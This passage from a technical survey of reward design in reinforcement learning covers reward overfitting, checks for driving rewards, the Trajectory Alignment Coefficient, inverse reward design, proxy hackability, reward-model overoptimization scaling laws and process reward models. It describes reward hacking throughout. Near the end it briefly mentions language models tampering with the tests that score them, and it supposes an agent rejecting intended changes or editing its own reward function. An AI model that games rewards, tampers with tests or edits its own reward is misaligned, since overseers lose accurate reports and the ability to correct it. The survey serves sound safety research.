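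Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07 between the two rankings of rewards, meaning they agreed on only about 54% of pairs. Tau was 0.04 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.5, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. Knowing which of two rewards worked better under one setting therefore barely helped predict which would work better under another.

One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs of 2,000 episodes each, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger, compared with 5,000 to 20,000 for agents with 0.99. The scale of the values the agents have to learn may explain part of the difference. A steady reward of −1 has a value of −5 with a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 with 0.99, which is twenty times as large in magnitude.

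How well a reward function worked also depended on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 reward functions written by experts. The rank correlations (tau) between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, DDQN, a variant of DQN, averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, averaged 107. PPO and A2C both performed best with the plain sparse reward.

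Noise probably lowers these taus somewhat, because ten runs are too few to reliably rank rewards that work about equally well. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so those comparisons reflect more than learning speed. But the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the comparisons with many more runs.

This kind of overfitting makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a researcher tunes a reward while working with a new algorithm and then runs an older one on the same reward, the older algorithm may do worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it. The same problem arises when a researcher removes one component of an algorithm to test whether that component helps.

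The 30 experts in Booth and colleagues' study had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and they tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the sparse reward, but 97% of the experts shaped the reward.

To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct at least in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on all of these experts' rewards with three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the experts had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. With DDQN, for example, agents trained on one expert's rejected reward averaged 138,092 steps without hunger, compared with 1,031 for agents trained on the chosen one.

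Booth and colleagues had offered a bonus for the best results with each expert's own algorithm, so it was sensible for the experts to tune their rewards to that algorithm. Problems arise when someone uses such a reward with a different algorithm.

### Sensible ratings with the wrong sum

A reward can also specify the wrong task no matter which algorithm learns from it. In Booth and colleagues' study, most such mistakes came from experts rating each situation in isolation. As they worked, 83% of the experts described rating situations this way, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up.

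The best policy under one expert's reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent received 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The expert reasoned that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, which sounds sensible because the agent can't eat while it is thirsty.

A simplified version of the task shows why. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the agent always becomes thirsty after ten steps of eating, and it never becomes thirsty at any other time. One round trip from the food to the water and back then earns

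- 9 × (−1) = −9 for walking to the water, hungry and thirsty
- 10 × 0.3 = 3 for drinking and walking back, only hungry
- 10 × 1 = 10 for eating

The round trip earns a total of 4 over 29 steps. Staying at the water for 29 steps earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. The agent therefore earns more reward by staying, although the true measure of success is 10 for the round trip and 0 for staying.

Changing the 0.3 to −0.3 keeps the four situations in the same order from best to worst, but the round trip now earns −2 and staying at the water earns −8.7, so the agent goes to eat. The best policy therefore depends on the size of the ratings and how long the agent spends in each situation, as well as on the order of the ratings.

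Because these durations depend on the layout, a reward can work in one layout and fail in another. Another expert's reward was −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. With food and water three steps apart, a round trip in the simplified task takes 17 steps and earns 11.85, compared with 8.5 for staying at the water. With nine steps between them, the round trip earns 14.55, barely more than the 14.5 for staying. In the real task, the agent can become thirsty on the way to the food and have to turn back, which favours staying. Booth and colleagues found that this reward was correct when food and water were close together, but not when they were furthest apart.

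The same expert had warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could make the agent collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but still got the numbers wrong. Of all the experts, 83% chose a reward that was correct in the easier layouts, but only 47% chose one that was correct even with food and water as far apart as possible. The program picked a random layout for each training run, so an expert who saw only easy layouts would not have noticed the mistake.

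### Checks for driving rewards

Knox and colleagues found similar mistakes when they reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function without retraining an agent.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour as well as measuring outcomes, and the designer has no good argument that this is safe |
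| Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours risks that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a consistent way that the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that people care about |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome |
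| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward to make agents perform better |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward function, the conditions that end an attempt, the discount factor or the length of a step |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning sign. Most of the published rewards failed tests for each of the first three checks.

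At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight, pass other vehicles or avoid changing lanes. These are rules of thumb for driving well, and it is easy to construct situations where following them would be a mistake. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

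The check on risk tolerance shows how reasonable numbers can combine badly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If a drive ends in a crash with probability p, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10(1 − p) − 50p = 0

The solution is p = 1/6, so this reward favours driving even if almost one drive in six ends in a crash. To move the break-even point to one crash in a million drives, the designer would have to set the return for a crash to about −10 million.

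Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping reward and reporting the return under each. After watching a trained agent, a designer may correct how the true reward measures outcomes or tune the shaping reward, but should not change the true reward just to make training go better. This would not prevent overfitting to an algorithm, but it would give the designer a fixed measure of success for detecting it.

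### Scoring a reward by how it ranks attempts

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped its boat from circling. Most people could say whether they preferred the circling boat or a finished race after watching both, even if they could not write a reward function for racing. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) uses such judgements to test a reward function. Muslimani and colleagues developed it because earlier measures either required the true reward or showed only whether a reward was misaligned, not by how much.

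A person compares pairs of attempts, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A TAC of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

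The driving example includes a fourth option, a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on five and differ on this one, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Computing the coefficient doesn't require training an agent on the reward being tested. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change it. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that, in endless tasks, potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged as long as the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states. If they don't, shaping could change the ranking, because it subtracts the potential of the starting state from each attempt's return.

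In a test of the coefficient, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water grid world. They could always watch video clips of 12 attempts, ranked from best to worst. With only the reward functions and the clips, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 93% when they could also see each reward function's coefficient, and a chart comparing the two rankings raised it to 95%. With the coefficient, their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a 1-to-7 scale. They also took about half as long, but that difference was not statistically significant.

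These conditions favoured the coefficient. The expert's ranking came directly from the true measure of success, so it contained no mistakes, and the time spent ranking the attempts was not counted. The participants also chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) dealt with some of these limitations in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One researcher acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the returns their weights gave the attempts in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

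The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The second group's average of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20, as it would if one reward always worked and the other four never did. One more successful reward in that group could have changed the result considerably.

Tuning the weights remained hard work. Participants adjusted them 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, which for attempts with returns G₁ and G₂ is the average of

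y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person prefers the first attempt and −1 if they prefer the second, and α controls how sharply the score responds to differences in return. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no single pair can dominate the average, which limits the effect of a mistaken judgement. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robotics tasks, these reward models did at least as well as ones trained with the standard method.

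A high coefficient does not guarantee good behaviour after training. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used the coefficient to evaluate reward functions, including some written by a language model, because training an agent on each would have taken a lot of computation. They see it as a strength that the coefficient tests how a reward ranks all attempts, not just the best. But training pushes an agent towards the attempts with the highest returns, so mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most.

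If someone had tested the boat-race score on 100 ordinary races, the coefficient would have been high, because boats that got further would mostly have hit more targets. Yet the highest-scoring policy was to circle in the lagoon. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using attempts that differ widely, for example from agents partly trained on several different rewards. Those attempts would include circling in the lagoon only if one of the agents had already discovered it.

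### Treating the written reward as evidence

The checks and the coefficient help a designer improve a reward before training. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead changes how the agent uses the reward. According to Booth and colleagues, the method treats the written reward as evidence of the designer's true goal and tries to infer that goal from it.

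The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The method assumes that designers check their rewards in some test environment. They are then more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces there is good by the standard of the true reward. If V(w) is the true return of the behaviour that a reward w produces in the test environment, then

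P(w | true reward) = exp(βV(w)) / (sum of exp(βV(w′)) over every reward w′ the designer might have written)

A larger β means a more reliable designer.

Suppose a designer tests the key robot in a house with a carpet and writes a reward that penalises driving on it. The only alternative was a reward without the penalty. With the penalty the robot goes round the carpet, and without it the robot drives straight across. If the robot's wheels damage carpets, going round is worth 10 to the designer and driving across is worth 7. If they don't, going round is worth 8, because it takes longer, and driving across is worth 10. With β = 1, the probability that the designer writes the penalty is

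- e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁷) ≈ 0.95 if the wheels damage carpets
- e⁸ / (e⁸ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.12 if they don't

If both possibilities were equally likely at first, seeing the penalty raises the probability of damage to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12) ≈ 0.89.

Now the robot enters a house with wet paint on part of the floor. The written reward has no penalty for driving through paint, so an ordinary agent would treat the painted area like any other. But the test house had no wet paint, so the designer would have been just as likely to write this reward whether or not paint mattered. The reward is therefore no evidence that driving through paint is harmless, and the robot remains as uncertain as before. If driving through paint might reduce the true reward by 20 and a detour reduces it by 1, the robot should take the detour unless it puts the probability of harm below 5%.

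Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. Many of their experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others, which is the kind of mistake the method is designed for. The paper also cites He and Dragan (2021), whose method searches for environments where the written reward encourages bad behaviour and shows them to the designers, who can then revise the reward themselves.

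Inverse reward design works only if the agent knows which environment the designer had in mind and which true rewards are possible. If none of the candidate rewards includes paint, the agent can't be uncertain about paint's value. Summing over every reward the designer might have written also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out the behaviour each one would produce. An agent that avoids everything missing from the test environment may also be too cautious to be useful.

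The study also casts doubt on the assumption that written rewards work well in the environments designers test, because about one expert in six chose a reward that failed even in the easier layouts. The method would treat the reward whose best policy was to drink forever as evidence that the expert wanted the agent to drink. Lowering β allows for more mistakes by the designer, but it also makes the written reward less informative about what the designer wants.

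## When optimising a proxy reward lowers the true one

Most rewards are proxies, so designers need to know how far they can optimise one before the true return falls. That depends on what they are willing to assume. If they assume nothing about how training proceeds, optimising almost any useful proxy could lower the true return. If they can bound how much the proxy differs from the true reward, they can work out when to stop training. If the two rewards agree in the situations that an existing policy visits, they can keep the new policy close to those situations.

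### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its return can never lower the true return. A proxy is *hackable* if the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The definition covers every pair because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through.

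"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy is unhackable if increasing it never lowers the true reward. One that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value by giving 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, which is worth more.

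Even the proxy that gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen fails once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state, so it is linear in these visit counts. The visit counts of all stochastic policies fill a solid region, and counts inside it can change slightly in any direction. Unless both returns increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Leaving aside rewards that give every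 policy the same return, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Rescaling and potential-based shaping preserve this ranking, but no real simplification of the task does.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because these sets still contain a solid region. But any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, two policies tie while no pair has yet swapped places, and the reward at that point is an unhackable proxy. The set of all deterministic policies is finite, which is why the proxy without the kitchen passed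 at first, but reinforcement learning algorithms usually train stochastic policies.

The definition is stricter than most designers need. It treats a tiny loss of true return the same as a disastrous one, and it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both limits and stress that a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. They still conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't be guaranteed to respect broader human values, and that developers should test a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

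### Why the true return rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes that training roughly follows the path along which the proxy return rises most steeply. Hackability, by contrast, does not depend on the order in which training visits policies. The paper measures the difference between two rewards as an angle in the space of visit counts. The angle is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically, and if it is less than 90°, both returns rise at first.

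Raising the proxy return starts to lower the true return when the path reaches the limit of what the agent can do. Suppose a cleaning robot has 30 minutes, and takes two minutes to put a piece of rubbish in the bin and one minute to push it under the rug. The true reward counts the pieces in the bin, while the proxy counts all pieces out of sight. Starting from a robot that does nothing, the steepest path for the proxy return increases binning and hiding equally until the robot bins 10 pieces, hides 10 and has no time left. The robot can then raise the proxy return only by binning one piece fewer for every two more it hides. The best policy under the proxy hides 30 pieces and bins none. Along this path, the proxy return rises from 0 to 20 to 30, while the true return rises from 0 to 10 and then falls back to 0.

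In general, the possible visit counts form a region with flat walls. When training reaches a wall, it follows the part of the proxy's direction that runs along the wall, which may lower the true return. Each new wall turns the path again. The closer the proxy is to the true reward, the less likely any turn is to lower the true return.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. The designer chooses an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

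(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

The length excludes any part of the reward that affects all policies equally. In the rubbish example, the angle is 45° and the proxy's vector, (1, 1), has length 1.41, so the threshold is 1. The first stretch gains 20 over a distance of 14.1, or 1.41 per unit. The stretch along the wall gains 10 over 22.4, or 0.45 per unit, which is below the threshold, so training stops with 10 pieces in the bin. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.25 and training would continue. Continuing would be correct, because the return under any true reward within 10° of the proxy also rises along this wall.

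The rule protects the true return for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, but if θ is too small, the true return may fall as far as it would without the rule. Measuring the distance also requires estimates of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In large environments, these estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation.

Optimising a proxy made the true return rise and then fall in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, rewards and settings. The researchers made the proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward in different proportions, so the figure doesn't measure how often rewards written by people fail.

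### Proxies that agree with the true reward in familiar situations

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have already seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this in *Correlated Proxies*. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that an existing *base policy* visits, and they call it hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

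Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But an agent that controls a few cars can raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway never has to slow down. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation in ordinary traffic is no evidence of what happens when a car does.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the change in true return, which depends on how far the new policy moves from the base policy:

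(gain in true return) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Returns here are discounted averages per step, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. It is the average of

(frequency under the new policy) / (frequency under the base policy) − 1

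over the situations that the new policy visits.

Suppose the base policy spends half its time in each of two kinds of situation, and the new policy spends all its time in the kind with the higher proxy reward. The new policy is in that kind of situation twice as often, so χ² is 1, and the proxy return rises by one standard deviation. With r = 0.8, the true return must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the new policy instead moves entirely into situations that made up 1% of the base policy's time, χ² is 99, and the proxy return would have to rise by about six standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement in the true return.

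The theorem suggests maximising the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Language-model training usually uses a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If a policy moves entirely into situations that took up 1% of the base policy's time, the KL divergence between their visit distributions is 4.6 and √χ² is about 10. For situations that took up 0.01% of its time, the values are 9.2 and 100. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages very unfamiliar behaviour much more strongly.

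The usual KL penalty also compares the policies' choices of action, not how often they reach each state. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the shortfall can accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalising differences in actions is equivalent to penalising differences in state visits. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the two penalties will differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

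### More capable agents and abrupt failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents become better at optimising a wrong reward. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

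With five of the nine rewards, the true return fell as the agents scored higher on the proxy. In four of these cases, it fell abruptly when the agents' strategy changed. In a task where a self-driving car had to join a highway, small networks merged by slightly slowing the cars behind. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed of traffic but left the car's passengers stuck. This behaviour was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

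Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true return, and more accurate data about COVID infections lowered it slightly. In Riverraid, longer training lowered the true return under a proxy reward that had seemed harmless as network size increased.

The proxy and true rewards were still positively correlated across the attempts of most trained agents. But correlation across one agent's attempts does not show how the two rewards would rank that agent against another with a different strategy.

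The experiment depends on the researchers' choice of true rewards. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the cost to the patient as the true objective and medical risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same task with health as the true objective and a proxy that favoured low cost. In both versions, the proxy left out something the researchers had decided mattered.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

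Learned reward models are also proxies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly they fail. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

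They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the initial benefit, and β sets how quickly it disappears. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives the peak:

d\* = e^(α/β − 1), where R(d\*) = βd\*

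The whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

For example, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55, where it is 0.3 × 7.4 ≈ 2.2. At twice that value of d, the gain has fallen to about 1.4, and at d ≈ 20 it is zero. The peak is very sensitive to β. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.25, the peak moves to d ≈ 13.5 and the maximum gain rises to about 3.4.

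In the experiments, β fell smoothly as reward models grew, while α stayed nearly the same. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This contrasts with the results of Pan and colleagues, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

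They also tested *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method, the gain followed d(α − βd), with different constants. They fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held. The formula for reinforcement learning is known to be wrong for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

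Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They favour this explanation because random errors in the reward model cannot easily explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise both follow bell curves, then choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the true score on average, but by less than the proxy score rises.

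*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the logarithm may not be essential.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe distance should depend on the amount of preference data. Their model treats the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can achieve an average gain larger than

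σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N random draws is roughly σ√(2 log N) above average. A KL divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, while M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, of which a share p are relevant. The smaller number limits the gain.

With 300,000 comparisons and an assumed p of 1%, the data limit the gain to about 4.2 standard deviations, and raising the KL divergence above about 9 brings no further gain. Ten times as much data raises the limit only to 4.7. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best gain rose roughly with √(log M) as the data increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted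 much worse.

This theory explains why the true score levels off, but not why it falls. Its proxy is the average true score given the data, so a higher expected proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Real reward models do worse because they can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers.

Gao and colleagues considered the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describes cases of newer models exploiting an automated judge's biases or tampering with the tests that score them. A curve based on distance alone may not predict when such strategies appear.

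### What the remedies cost

Stopping training early may give up further improvement. The rule from Karwowski and colleagues prevented every drop in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as the return could fall under at least one possible true reward within the chosen angle, even though the return would keep rising under most of them. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

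Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Policies at the same distance from the starting model had the same gold score with or without the penalty, although this may depend on the training settings. A designer can use their curve to decide where to stop, but only if they can measure the true score at several distances or use constants from a similar case.

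Fresh feedback could allow training to go further. If developers divide the total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the example above, using two stages instead of one would raise the gain from 2.2 to about 3.8 over the same distance. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances add up to the total. Each stage also requires new human judgements.

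Staying near a trusted policy works well if good behaviour is also nearby. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several tasks, including three that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives the median true return over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
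| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

With the chi-squared penalty, agents achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The best pandemic policy was probably very different from the base policy, and a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour discourages good strategies along with bad ones. These figures are for the best penalty strength in each task, which a designer who can't measure the true return would have to guess. In the chatbot task, the researchers did not train on the "true" reward because they found that it, too, could be hacked.

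Another approach keeps the proxy but gives less weight to rewards that seem unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained several value estimators and simulated several human annotators. The agent then chose actions by the score

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the average estimated value, σₘ is the disagreement among the estimators and σₕ is the disagreement among the annotators. The other symbols are adjustable weights. An action with a value of 8 and a weighted uncertainty of 3 scores 2, while one with a value of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.25 scores 4, so the agent prefers the safer action.

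In a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with DQN. The average reward per episode also fell, from about 166 to 1.23. Singha presents this as the intended result of avoiding the traps, but the agent probably also seldom reached the real goal, which was worth 10 points. It still visited traps 274 times in 100 episodes, which at 4 points each would add about 11 points per episode, so the rest of its reward must have been negative.

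The method relies on large errors in the reward coming with large uncertainty. This fails when everyone agrees on a wrong reward, as with the boat race score, where the points for each target were clear. The formula also makes the agent prefer uncertain actions when values are negative. An action with a value of −8 scores −8 with no uncertainty but −2 with an uncertainty of 3.

Developers could instead train as usual and try to detect bad policies afterwards. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one, where guessing would score 50%.

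### Rewards and what an agent comes to pursue

An agent trained with a correct reward can still behave wrongly in new situations. Suppose the key robot receives the right reward, but during training the person is always at the front door. The robot could learn to take keys to people or to take keys to front doors, and both policies would earn the full reward. If the person later waits in the garden, a robot that learned to take keys to front doors will fail. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and rewriting the reward would not fix it, because the reward was already correct. More varied training would help, but only with differences that the designer thought to include.

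Alex Turner made a broader objection in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a policy-gradient update, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the computations that led to an action. The agent doesn't need to represent the reward or have it as a goal. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that a trained agent will seek reward wherever it can, or that the reward function describes what the agent wants.

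One reply is that training favours behaviour that earns reward, whatever the agent's goals are. The boat could learn to circle without wanting points. The failures that Pan and Gao measured would therefore be just as serious even if Turner is right. His argument matters more for predicting what agents will do outside training, where the reward no longer corrects them.

In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that agents can pursue something other than their reward, but argues that designing better rewards is still essential. He considers a future kind of AI that plans by judging possible actions with a learned value function. Training makes this function approximate the reward, but the two can differ in new situations. For example, an addictive drug would be rewarding, but people can avoid it because they have learned to value not becoming addicted. An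 agent could likewise reject a change that its designers intended, or edit its own reward function before training could correct it.

More training would bring the agent's values closer to the reward, including the reward's mistakes, but less training would leave more room for accidental goals. Byrnes therefore thinks that stopping all updates to the agent's values after a fixed time is too crude. Limiting only certain updates might help, but he doesn't claim to know which ones.

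He also argues that rewards based only on visible behaviour have a basic weakness, because a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. A reward could instead depend partly on the agent's internal activity, as he believes human social instincts do. This is a research proposal that relies on a disputed account of the brain and concerns a type of AI that does not yet exist. Such a reward would also be a proxy, and training could favour internal activity that the reward function misclassifies.

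## Step-level and outcome rewards in training language models

A developer who trains a language model to solve mathematics problems can reward the final answer or each step of the solution. An outcome reward usually comes from a verifier, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Few programs can check free-form reasoning line by line, so a process reward usually comes from another neural network, a *process reward model* (PRM). Its dense feedback can in theory exponentially reduce the search needed on hard problems. But a PRM is a learned proxy, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

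### Training a process reward model and using its scores

A PRM is trained on solutions in which a person or a program has labelled each step. The best-known collection, PRM800K, comes from a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. It contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps but covers only about 12,000 problems.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used this collection to turn the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B into a PRM. They replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score, and trained the model to classify steps as correct or incorrect. They trained only the new layer for three passes through the data, then the whole network for one more.

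A language model can produce cheaper labels. One method finishes the solution many times from each step and records how often it reaches the right answer, so it needs a known answer. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, removed this requirement by having a model check every solution 16 times and taking the majority verdict on each step. On a test of finding the first error in a solution, the resulting PRM scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 66.4 for a PRM trained on labels from a checker that could see the right answer. Rahman and colleagues think knowing the answer misled the checker, which tended to accept flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that did not.

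To use the scores in training, Cheng and colleagues attach each one to the last token of its step and give every other token a reward of 0. The advantage of a token is then

(outcome reward − baseline) + (sum of step rewards from this token onward − baseline)

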